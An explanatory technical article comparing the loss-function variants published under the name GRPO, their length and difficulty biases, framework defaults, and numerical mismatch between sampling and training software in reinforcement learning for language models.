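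A run is easier to copy when its developers publish its settings. The paper that introduced GRPO does not specify its hyperparameters, according to a comment in its entry in Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which pairs papers with TRL code for their methods.

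## GRPO: one algorithm name, several loss functions

A team from ByteDance and two universities trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, with GRPO. The model scored 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions. DeepSeek had reported 47% for its own reinforcement learning on the same model. The team's paper, *DAPO* (2025), suggests that DeepSeek's report left out important training details. Results are also hard to reproduce because papers and programs use the name GRPO for different loss functions.

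### The objective and why it displaced PPO

For each prompt, the program samples a group of G answers from the old policy and gives each answer a reward R. It then maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref})\Big)\right]$$

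$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in answer i, and ρ is PPO's probability ratio for one token. The clipped term comes from PPO. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whereas PPO estimates a separate one for each token. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) say this shared advantage is a likely reason GRPO made their models' search queries less safe than PPO did.

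GRPO is attractive mainly because it needs less memory and compute than PPO. It drops the value network, which *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out is usually as large as the policy. Work on reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, often drops other networks too. The reward usually comes from a rule that checks the final answer, so no reward model is needed, and without a KL penalty no reference model is needed either. That leaves only the policy out of the four networks in PPO-based RLHF. DeepSeek also set an influential example by training R1-Zero with GRPO directly from a base model, without supervised fine-tuning. Some projects that tried to reproduce R1-Zero still used PPO.

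### Averaging over answers or over tokens

The factor 1/|y_i| averages the loss within each answer before the program averages across answers. Suppose two wrong answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens, and both have an advantage of −1. Each token of the short answer contributes −0.01 and each token of the long one −0.001, so the update penalises each token of the long answer a tenth as much. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this teaches the policy to make its wrong answers longer. Among correct answers, the factor favours shorter ones, because each of their tokens is reinforced more strongly.

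*DAPO* instead sums the loss over all tokens in the group and divides by the number of tokens. If the group contained only these two answers, every token would contribute −1/1,100. This gives tokens equal weight across answers to the same prompt, but not across prompts. As written, the formula gives a token in a group of 1,000-token answers a tenth of the weight of a token in a group of 100-token answers. Liu and colleagues divide by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, which gives tokens the same weight in every group.

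Liu and colleagues found that the PPO code in TRL, OpenRLHF, verl and two research projects divides the loss by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where programs pack text into blocks of equal length, so dividing by that length only rescales the loss. In reinforcement learning, answers vary in length, so the division changes what the policy learns.

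### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose a group has eight answers, each with a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If only one is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the correct answer's advantage is 0.875/0.331, or about 2.65. If four are correct, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer's advantage is 0.5/0.5, or 1.

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Correct, without the division | Wrong, without the division |
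|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 |

The division triples the advantages when one answer differs from the other seven, but only doubles them in an evenly split group. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because very hard and very easy prompts gain weight relative to the rest. Those prompts still have less total weight than evenly split ones. The absolute values of the eight advantages sum to 5.3 with one correct answer and 8 with four, compared with 1.75 and 4 without the division.

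Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the scale of the rewards irrelevant. *DAPO* gives wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of 0, which leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged but would double them in a version without the division. That version is close to an older algorithm, RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. For a lone correct answer in a group of eight, RLOO gives an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, which is 8/7 of the 0.875 that GRPO gives without the division. Liu and colleagues show that the two advantages differ only by this constant factor, which a change in the learning rate can offset.

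### The clipping range and the probability ratio

With the usual ε of 0.2, the loss gives no incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to more than 0.012 in one round of updates. A token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. The DAPO team found that the policy's answers quickly lost variety with this range, until some groups contained nearly identical answers. They raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times the old probability and left the lower one at 0.8. The rare token can then reach 0.0128 in one round, and the limit resets with each new batch of answers. If the token reached its limit ten times in a row, its probability would be 0.062 with the old range and 0.118 with the new one.

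*Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning* prints the GRPO formula with one probability ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token. The ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each token has become 0.2% more likely, every token ratio is 1.002, far inside the clipping range. The product is 1.22 for an answer of 100 tokens and 7.4 for one of 1,000, both outside the range. The printed version may be shorthand for code that works token by token, but a reader who implements it as printed would get an algorithm that clips very different updates.

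### Where the KL penalty enters

PPO-based RLHF usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it directly in the loss. The position matters more for GRPO because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's mean. If all the answers in a group have drifted equally far from the reference model, a penalty in the reward lowers all their rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the mean cancels it.

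The penalty in the loss also needs a suitable estimator. The exact KL divergence is an average over every possible next token, so programs often estimate it from the sampled token alone. Two common estimators are

$$k_1=\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{ref}} \qquad\qquad k_3=\frac{\pi_{ref}}{\pi_\theta}-1-\log\frac{\pi_{ref}}{\pi_\theta}$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. k₁ is 0.223 for the first token and −0.182 for the second, and k₃ is 0.023 and 0.018. Both average 0.020, the exact divergence.

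Their gradients differ, however. On the first update after sampling, k₁ in the loss pushes down the log-probability of every sampled token with equal strength. These pushes cancel on average, as they would if every token had the same advantage, so k₁ doesn't systematically pull the policy towards the reference model. The k₃ estimator, the usual choice for GRPO, multiplies each push by 1 − π_ref/π_θ. This factor is +0.2 for the token the policy overuses and −0.2 for the one it underuses, so the update moves both probabilities towards the reference. Two programs could therefore report the same KL value and β but restrain the policy to different degrees.

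Many projects drop the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues set its coefficient β to zero because a rule that checks answers, unlike a reward model, stays accurate however far the policy moves. The DAPO team adds that a policy learning to write long solutions has to move far from its starting point. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), which applies GRPO to questions about images, keeps the penalty, with β set to 0.04.

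Published formulas labelled "GRPO" combine these choices in different ways. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on various open base models, averages over all tokens in the group. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula with neither division, so it is much closer to Liu and Chen's corrected version than to the original.

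| Formula called "GRPO" in | Division by length | Probability ratio | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO*, as its baseline | By the length of each answer | One per token | Inside the token average |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | By the number of tokens in the group | One per token | Outside the token average |
| *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization* | None | One per answer | One per answer |
| Liu, Li and colleagues | None | None | None |

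### The Dr. GRPO experiment

Liu and colleagues call their corrected version Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". It removes the divisions by answer length and by the standard deviation. They trained the small base model Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and Dr. GRPO on questions from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. At first, answers grew longer with both methods as the reward rose. GRPO's answers kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO's did not grow out of control. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's. The team claims that Dr. GRPO preserves accuracy but does not claim an improvement.

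The experiment removes both divisions at once, so it does not isolate the effect of either. Still, one would expect removing the division by length to make wrong answers shorter. The team also saw similar growth under GRPO in a Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining.

It is less clear whether the bias explains the long answers of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which many researchers took as a sign of developing reasoning. Liu and colleagues compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 MATH questions. Wrong answers had grown from an average of 1,039 characters to 8,206 and correct ones from 621 to 4,965, about eightfold in both cases. The bias should lengthen wrong answers more than correct ones. The comparison is rough because it excludes answers that hit the length limit, which may hide the longest wrong ones, and because training changed which questions the model got wrong.

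### What each part of DAPO added

The DAPO team closed the gap to DeepSeek's score by adding five techniques to their GRPO baseline, one after another.

| Version | AIME 2024 score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO baseline | 30 | |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 | +6 |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | +2 |
| + penalise very long answers gradually | 41 | +3 |
| + average the loss over tokens | 42 | +1 |
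| + replace prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 | +8 |

The largest gain came from choosing which prompts to train on. If all 16 answers to a prompt are correct, they have equal rewards and their advantages are zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. This happens with more prompts as the policy improves. The program therefore keeps sampling until the batch contains only prompts with both correct and incorrect answers.

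The baseline penalized every answer that hit the length limit, even if its reasoning was sound. The final version deducts nothing up to 16,384 tokens, then increases the penalty linearly to a full point at 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Averaging over tokens added only one point, less than a third of a question on this test, although the team says it also made training more stable. The order in which the team added its techniques may have affected this figure, because a technique that controls long answers leaves less for a later one to fix. Similarly, the code's share of PPO's lead over TRPO depended on which change Engstrom and colleagues made first. Each score is an average over 32 passes through the test, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but doesn't measure how much the score would change if the model were trained again with a new seed.

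### A claim of 7.3 and 15.7 points

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026), a proposal for recording what AI agents do during tests, credits Dr. GRPO with large score gains, not just shorter answers. According to the paper, Dr. GRPO corrects only how the loss is averaged, with no change to data, model or algorithm, and scores 7.3 points higher on AIME 2024 than the model SimpleRL-Zero-7B and 15.7 points higher than PRIME-Zero-7B.

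The Dr. GRPO paper does not support the claimed gaps of 7.3 points over PRIME-Zero and 15.7 over SimpleRL-Zero. Its 7-billion-parameter model scores 43.3, compared with 16.7 for PRIME-Zero and 26.7 for SimpleRL-Zero, so the gaps are 26.6 and 16.6 points. A gap of 7.3 should also be impossible, because scores based on one answer to each of 30 questions move in steps of 3.3 points. The claimed figures probably come from a misread table or chart, since they equal 43.3 minus the two models' scores on a different benchmark, Minerva (36.0 for PRIME-Zero and 27.6 for SimpleRL-Zero).

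The models in this comparison also differ in more than the averaging. SimpleRL-Zero used PPO, and PRIME-Zero came from a method that also rewards intermediate steps. Liu and colleagues say these projects built on Qwen2.5 base models, but do not establish that all three models started from the same weights or trained on the same questions. Over five benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's lead shrinks, with a score of 51.4 against 48.0 for PRIME-Zero and 46.6 for SimpleRL-Zero. The experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model is the like-for-like comparison, and the clear benefit there was shorter wrong answers.

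### Defaults in TRL, verl and OpenRLHF

Masters and colleagues' claims about the code of the training frameworks are better supported. They report, without listing the values, that TRL, verl and OpenRLHF have different defaults for three choices that DAPO changed: whether to drop groups with identical rewards, how to average the loss, and whether the upper and lower clipping limits can differ.

TRL alone offers several versions of GRPO. Its configuration file lets a user choose between loss types called grpo, dr_grpo, dapo and bnpo, and separately set whether the probability ratio covers a token or a whole answer. Masters and colleagues conclude that two papers reporting "GRPO" are not comparable unless they name the variant. This holds for any claim about why one recipe scored higher than another, but it is too strong if a reader only wants to know which complete recipe scored higher.

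In verl, one setting switches between averaging the loss over all tokens and summing it within each answer before averaging across answers. If the answers average 1,000 tokens, the second option gives a loss about 1,000 times as large. Adam cancels much of that difference in scale, but not the difference in the relative weight of long and short answers.

Frameworks also handle crashes in the reward code differently. TRL marks the reward as missing and skips it when adding up the scores from several reward functions. Another library, Verifiers, records a zero and includes it in the group's average, which changes the GRPO advantage of every answer in the group. Suppose four of eight answers are correct but the checker crashes on one of the four. The mean falls from 0.5 to 0.375. With GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation, the advantage of the affected answer changes from +1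 to −0.77, so the update discourages a correct answer, and the advantages of the other three correct answers rise from +1 to +1.29.

### Rankings that change with model size

A fair comparison of algorithms should hold all of this code constant. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, put 51 algorithms into one framework and compared eight of them on Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. The main test was GSM8K, 1,319 school mathematics problems. The table includes GRPO, supervised fine-tuning and four methods that learn from preferences: DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO.

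| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| GRPO, token-level version | 58.0% | Not run |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

SimPO moves from last place to first, and supervised fine-tuning falls from second place to last. Li attributes the reversal to model size. The 7B runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, but LoRA made little difference at 3B.

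Answer formatting explains much of the 7B ranking. An answer counts only if it appears in the required format. According to Li, extracting answers more leniently would lower SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raise supervised fine-tuning's by 3.9. SimPO's lead would then shrink from 9.4 points to about 0.6, which is too small to measure with 1,319 problems. The 7B model may therefore have learned from SimPO mainly how to present its answers.

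A bug in how the program passed the seed to PyTorch's data sampler also made supposedly different runs identical, which is presumably why several 7B scores have a standard deviation of exactly zero. Li fixed the bug, then repeated runs with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. At 3 billion, DPO had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, though from only two seeds. At 7B, DPO, IPO and KTO differ by 1.2 to 3.7 points, so new seeds could change their order.

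Li ranks the choice of loss function as the least important factor, with an effect of about one point. Li bases this on 20 variants of DPO, each run with five seeds, none of which was significantly better than the original. But DPO's standard deviation was 2.3 points, and with five runs per method, a test can reliably detect only differences about twice that large. One variant, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO and still did not meet the strict significance threshold that 19 comparisons require.

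The GRPO variants in the same study differed far more. At 1.5 billion parameters, the token-level version scored 58.0%, while GSPO and CISPO, which work on whole answers, scored 39.6% and 5.2%. The GSPO and CISPO scores come from checkpoints after the first of three passes through the data. Li calls the CISPO result a pathological failure, and a score so far below the starting model's suggests a bug or unsuitable settings. Every method used the same learning rate, which isolates the effect of the loss function but puts any method that needs a different rate at a disadvantage.

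### An ordering that survived a change of framework

Some comparisons are less sensitive to the code. Liu, Li and colleagues compared GRPO with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a fixed teacher model supervises every token. They measured accuracy against total training computation. GRPO did better than distillation from separately trained teachers, and it still did when the team varied nine factors one at a time, including learning rate, batch size, student size and framework (verl or Tinker).

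The gaps were often large. On programming problems, GRPO reached 46.4% accuracy, while distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 36.7% after about 76 times as much computation. A framework change that shifts scores by a few points would not reverse a gap that large, but it could easily reverse the one- to four-point differences between DPO, IPO and KTO.

Distillation with one sampled answer per prompt instead of eight beat GRPO on mathematics for the same computation, but not on programming or on a mixture of subjects. The choice of teacher mattered even more. When the teacher was a copy of the student already trained with GRPO, distillation with one answer per prompt matched the teacher's accuracy in mathematics with a fiftieth of the computation GRPO used, not counting the teacher's training.

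## When the sampling software and the training software disagree

Frameworks such as verl and OpenRLHF usually run the policy in two programs. An inference engine, most often vLLM or SGLang, generates the answers, and a trainer, such as FSDP or Megatron, computes the gradients. Both load the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The policy-gradient formula assumes that the samples come from the policy being updated, so this training-inference mismatch can bias the updates. Researchers have blamed it for runs in which the reward rose for hundreds of steps and then collapsed. They disagree about whether the underlying problem is the number format, the learning rate or something else in the software.

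### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Sampling and training use separate software for speed. Sampling is the main limit on how fast GRPO can train, according to *training inference mismatch*, a page in the documentation of Swift, another framework. An inference engine generates each answer one token at a time, for many prompts at once. The trainer already has the finished answer, so it can process all the tokens in parallel.

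Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In BF16, the 16-bit format that most language-model training uses, the next number above 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Programs keep many sums in 32 bits to limit these errors, but they still round to 16 bits repeatedly on the way through the network.

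The order of additions depends on the kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics processor, and inference engines and trainers use different ones. A kernel may also divide its work differently when the batch is larger. Splitting a matrix across eight processors changes the order too, because each processor produces its own partial sum. Sometimes the number formats also differ. *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which vLLM samples in BF16 while the trainer computes gradients in 32 bits.

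These differences also prevent researchers from reproducing a run exactly. verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* reports that, under default settings, two runs with identical configurations can produce different reward curves, partly because request timing changes which prompts share a batch.

### From one token to a whole answer

Because token ratios multiply, small gaps between the two programs grow over a long answer. Suppose their log-probabilities differ by 0.01 per token. Over 1,000 tokens, gaps that all have the same sign add up to 10, and the ratio for the answer is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the signs are random, the gaps mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.01 × √1000 = 0.32, which gives a ratio of about 1.4.

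*Relax* (2026), which describes a training system, reports a gap of this size, averaging 0.0122 for the model Qwen3-4B in BF16. In FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16, the average gap was 0.0016. Over 1,000 tokens, a gap of 0.0016 per token gives a ratio of about 5 if the gaps all have the same sign, and about 1.05 if their signs are random.

Even a small gap can push the policy in a direction that has nothing to do with the reward. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula from earlier work by Marek and Ryabinin to separate this push from the useful part of the update:

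$$\mathbb{E}_q[A\,s] = \mathbb{E}_q[A]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s] + \mathrm{Cov}_q(A, s), \qquad s = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$$

Here q is the sampler's distribution over the next token, p is the trainer's, and A is the advantage. If q and p are equal, the average of s is zero, so the product of averages, called the drift, is zero too. If they differ, the drift can change the policy even when no token is better than another, as in the earlier example of a temperature used only for sampling. A positive average advantage moves the trainer's distribution towards the sampler's, and a negative one moves it away. Subtracting the group's mean reward does not remove the drift, because partial answers that are heading for a correct solution still have positive advantages on average, and those that already contain a mistake have negative ones.

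If the trainer computes both probabilities in PPO's ratio, as it does in standard GRPO, the ratio starts at 1 even when the sampling and training software disagree, so checking its starting value does not reveal the problem.

### Seven bits or ten

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch to the number format. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between the exponent, which sets the range, and the mantissa, which sets the precision.

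| | BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent bits | 8 | 5 |
| Mantissa bits | 7 | 10 |
| Next number above 1 | 1.0078 | 1.00098 |
| Largest number | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 65,500 |

BF16 became the standard because its wide range makes pretraining stable. With FP16, small gradients can round to zero, so programs multiply the loss by a large factor before computing gradients and divide the gradients by it afterwards. Qi and colleagues argue that pretraining has already settled the range of a model's weights, so reinforcement learning can give up range for precision.

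They first compared the two programs without any training, on answers from a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. Test scores hardly changed (29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16 and 30.9% in FP16), so the finer format alone does not make the model better at mathematics.

The training experiments used 1,460 MATH problems that the model solved in 20% to 80% of 40 attempts. The model could already solve each problem some of the time, so a sound algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. In BF16, GRPO without its two divisions peaked at 73% in verl and 84% in another framework, Oat, and then collapsed. A correction that reweights each token raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but did not prevent the collapse. A correction applied to whole answers kept training stable, but learning was slow and accuracy stopped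 at 95%. With FP16 for both sampling and training, accuracy reached 99%. On AIME 2024, the FP16 model scored 39%, compared with 34% for the best stable BF16 method.

Other models gave similar results. In BF16, OctoThinker-3B, which derives from Llama, became unstable after about 150 steps, and a Qwen model trained with LoRA collapsed after about 600. Both trained smoothly in FP16. The team does not report how the collapse points vary between seeds, but the overall pattern held across models, algorithms and two frameworks, so it is unlikely to be due to luck.

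The algorithms also performed almost identically in FP16. A ranking of algorithms in BF16 may therefore partly reflect how well they tolerate the mismatch, and it could disappear with a different number format.

### A collapse in FP16

Four months later, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, reported an FP16 run that collapsed much as their BF16 runs had. Their BF16 run of Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems failed at around step 300, when the mismatch also rose sharply. Cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch low at the same numerical precision. They conclude that the mismatch depends on the weights that training has produced, as well as on rounding.

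They argue for a lower learning rate because progress per step is roughly proportional to the rate, while the damage from noisy gradients is proportional to its square. A tenfold cut therefore reduces progress about tenfold and the damage a hundredfold. In the same derivation, the effect of biased gradients shrinks only in proportion to the rate, so a lower rate does not remove a systematic push in the wrong direction.

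A low learning rate from the start wastes time, so Zhang and colleagues keep the normal rate at first and then halve it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its original value. They choose the interval based on the length of the answers, which roughly tripled around step 100. Under their assumptions, the error in the gradient is at most a constant times the square of the answer length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold. On the 4-billion-parameter model, answers grew suddenly at about step 110. Halving the rate every 125 or 204 steps prevented a collapse, but halving it every 250 did not. On the 8-billion-parameter model, answers grew at about step 90, and halving the rate every 160 steps worked best. From these two cases, the team recommends an interval of 1.8 times the step at which answers lengthen, but this rule still needs testing on other models.

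The same schedule stabilised the FP16 run. This contradicts the claim that FP16 is enough, but the two teams' experiments differ in several ways.

| | Qi and colleagues, main test | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Small model already trained to reason | Qwen3 base models |
| Training problems | 1,460, all within reach | About 13,000 |
| Answers per problem | 8 | 16 |
| Gradient steps per batch | 4 | 1 |
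| Programs using FP16 | Both | Not stated |
| FP16 evidence | Several models and algorithms | One experiment |

The most important missing detail is which programs used FP16. If Zhang and colleagues switched only the trainer to FP16, vLLM still rounded to 7 bits and much of the mismatch remained. The type of starting model is a less likely explanation, because Qi and colleagues also found that larger Qwen3 base models trained more stably in FP16 than in BF16.

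The two papers also disagree about which correction works. In BF16, training collapsed with Qi and colleagues' token-level correction but not with their answer-level one. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, only a token-level correction avoided collapse. Neither paper reports repeating these comparisons with different seeds, so chance could account for part of the disagreement.

Settling the question would require training the same model on the same dataset with each format, with both a constant and a falling learning rate, and with several seeds for each combination. It would also require runs in which the two programs give exactly the same probabilities. If those runs collapsed too, the mismatch could not be the cause.

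### A compiler setting and weights that do not move

Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, ran part of this experiment at NVIDIA, with Qi and colleagues' starting model and 1,460 problems. Their BF16 runs collapsed only when vLLM used TorchInductor, a compiler that rewrites operations to run faster. Turning off its optimisations prevented the collapse and slowed each training step by less than 2%. The same happened with a second model and with the vLLM versions they used, 0.12 to 0.17. Low precision alone is therefore not enough to cause a collapse on this task. The comparison with the 2025 result is not exact, because each round of training used 512 problems instead of 64.

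The NVIDIA team then made the two programs agree to the last bit. FP16 still learned in fewer steps than BF16, so it must have an advantage unrelated to the mismatch. The team attributes this to rounding, which leaves more weights unchanged in BF16. The optimiser updates a 32-bit copy of each weight, and the program rounds this copy to 16 bits for sampling and for computing gradients. For a typical weight of 0.025, the rounded value changes only after the copy has moved by about 0.000061 in BF16 or 0.0000076 in FP16. One update moves the copy by about 0.000001, so a typical weight needs about 61 updates in the same direction in BF16 and 8 in FP16. After the first four updates, 1.2% of the BF16 weights had changed, compared with 9.2% of the FP16 weights.

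Stochastic rounding fixes this without changing the number format. If a weight lies a tenth of the way from one BF16 value up to the next, the program rounds it up with 10% probability and down otherwise, so on average the rounded weight follows every update. BF16 with stochastic rounding learned as fast as FP16 on models of up to 30 billion parameters. Doubling the learning rate also closed the gap in speed, but at high reward levels it moved the policy about 1.5 times as far from the reference model, measured by KL divergence.

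FP16 has its own weakness on very large models. In preliminary runs with a 397-billion-parameter model, numbers often exceeded FP16's range, and each time the program had to skip an update and discard the answers sampled for that update.

These results suggest that Qi and colleagues saw two separate benefits of FP16, a smaller mismatch and weights that respond sooner. The results do not explain the FP16 collapse in *Beyond Precision*, because the NVIDIA team did not repeat that experiment. A smaller mismatch also does not always change the final reward much. In the *Relax* test, FP16 reached positive rewards after about 15 steps instead of 30, but the final rewards differed by less than 0.03.

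### Reweighting the samples

Importance sampling leaves the two programs as they are and corrects the update. It multiplies each sample's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities, usually with an upper limit C:

$$w = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{train}}{\pi_{infer}},\ C\right)$$

A program can apply this weight to each token or to the whole answer. With a gap of 0.01 per token, the token weights are all about 1.01 or 0.99, which hardly changes the update. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a token's weight corrects only the choice of that token, not the probability of reaching the text before it. The weight for a whole answer corrects both, but it can range from 1/22,000 to 22,000 in the worst case above. With weights this uneven, a few answers can dominate a batch, which slows learning. Qi and colleagues set C to 3 and discarded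 answers with weights above it.

The correction needs an extra pass through the network when the program does not already compute the necessary probabilities. Assuming that computing gradients takes twice as long as a forward pass, Qi and colleagues estimate that the extra pass takes up about 25% of the new training time, which makes training about a third longer. They also object that the correction tunes the weights for the trainer's probabilities, although users will run the model in an inference engine.

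The best correction depends on the cause of the mismatch. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on number puzzles, with three runs per setting. They compared two faulty samplers, one that rounded weights to 8 bits and one that kept its starting weights throughout. Sampler weights also become stale in asynchronous systems, where sampling continues while the trainer updates the policy. They measured the distance between each trained model and a normally trained one, then divided it by the distance between two normal runs.

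| Correction | 8-bit sampler: distance | Test accuracy | Stale sampler: distance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 0.74 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Removing the drift | 0.80 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Both | 1.11 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |

Normal training reached 46.5%. With the 8-bit sampler, each of the three corrections brought the model about as close to a normal run as two normal runs are to each other. With the stale sampler, none of them did, and removing only the drift left the model far from a normal run.

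Li and colleagues also found that the numerical part of the mismatch stayed about constant, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw it grow. Both can be right, because the shorter run covered only 40 steps and the longer run failed at step 300.

### Making the two programs agree

Batch-invariant kernels give a prompt the same result whatever else is in the batch. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab described how to use them to make inference repeatable. Even with repeatable sampling, the sampler's results can still differ from the trainer's every time.

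Full agreement requires matching operations in both programs. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how developers checked every kernel in the forward pass, reused vLLM's kernels in the trainer TorchTitan, and wrote new code for the gradients. In a demonstration with Qwen3 1.7B, vLLM (2025) reports higher reward over 100 steps with matching kernels than with different ones. Matching the operations takes engineering work and slows training. Because of the slowdown, Nazemi and colleagues used exact agreement only for their most tightly controlled experiments.

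When a model uses tools, the time they take varies from run to run, which changes the order in which requests reach the engine. As a result, verl can guarantee identical rollouts only for single-turn tasks.

Mixture-of-experts models need a further remedy. In each layer, a router scores several subnetworks, called experts, and sends the token to those with the highest scores. If two experts score 0.301 and 0.300, a rounding error can reverse their order and send the token through different weights. This can change the token's probability much more than ordinary rounding would. Routing replay avoids this by recording the inference engine's choices and making the trainer use the same experts. *Avalon-M1* (2026) combined it with 32-bit calculations in the routers and the last layer. The program has to store and transfer the recorded choices, which number 3.84 million for a 10,000-token answer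 if the model picks 8 experts per token in each of 48 layers. Replay also doesn't remove the rounding differences inside each expert.

### When an upgrade changes the run

The version of the inference engine can also affect results. Masters and colleagues cite a report to OpenRLHF's developers that reward curves from vLLM 0.8.1 and 0.8.3 diverged with the same seed. One pair of curves is weak evidence that the version change caused the divergence, because runs with identical configurations can also diverge.

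*vLLM V0 to V1* documents a clearer case. After a move to vLLM's rewritten engine, the reward, the entropy (a measure of how varied the policy's choices are) and the KL divergence differed from those of the old version. The team first checked that the new engine returned log-probabilities in the form the trainer expected, and did not change the training objective until the two engines agreed. The final run closely matched the old one.

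When rewards drop after an upgrade, the cause can be a bug in the user's own code. In *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a developer of the training library prime-rl reported worse rewards after installing a new version of vLLM. Changes to how vLLM calculated log-probabilities were suspected, but the cause was a bug in how the developer's trainer loaded saved weights.

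The sampler and the trainer can even end up with different text. Masters and colleagues describe a problem in verl, reproduced by six users, in which the trainer's tokeniser inserted an empty reasoning block into Qwen3-4B's turns. This shifted the record of which tokens the model had generated by tens of places. Li and colleagues avoid such errors by passing the sampled token IDs directly to the trainer instead of converting them to text and back.

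## Gains in mathematical and coding ability measured over repeated runs

Researchers usually judge a new training method for language models by a benchmark score. If a model scores 40% on a mathematics test before training and 43% afterwards, the gain may come from the method or from chance. The model's answers would change if the test were repeated, its score would change with another set of equally hard questions, and retraining with a new seed would produce a different model. An error bar covers only the sources of chance included in its calculation, and most published error bars leave out retraining.

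### Answers, questions and seeds

Suppose a test has Q questions, the model answers each one K times, and p is its chance of answering a particular question correctly. The variance of the score is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) \approx \sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{Q} + \frac{\mathrm{mean}\left[p(1-p)\right]}{QK}$$

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation between training runs. The middle term comes from the choice of questions, and the last term comes from sampling the answers. In an invented example, the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half, and σ_seed is 2 points. The standard deviations, in percentage points, are as follows.

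| Test | From sampling answers | From the choice of questions | From retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions, 1 answer each | 5.5 | 7.3 | 2 | 9.3 |
| 30 questions, 32 answers each | 1.0 | 7.3 | 2 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 questions, 1 answer each | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2 | 2.5 |

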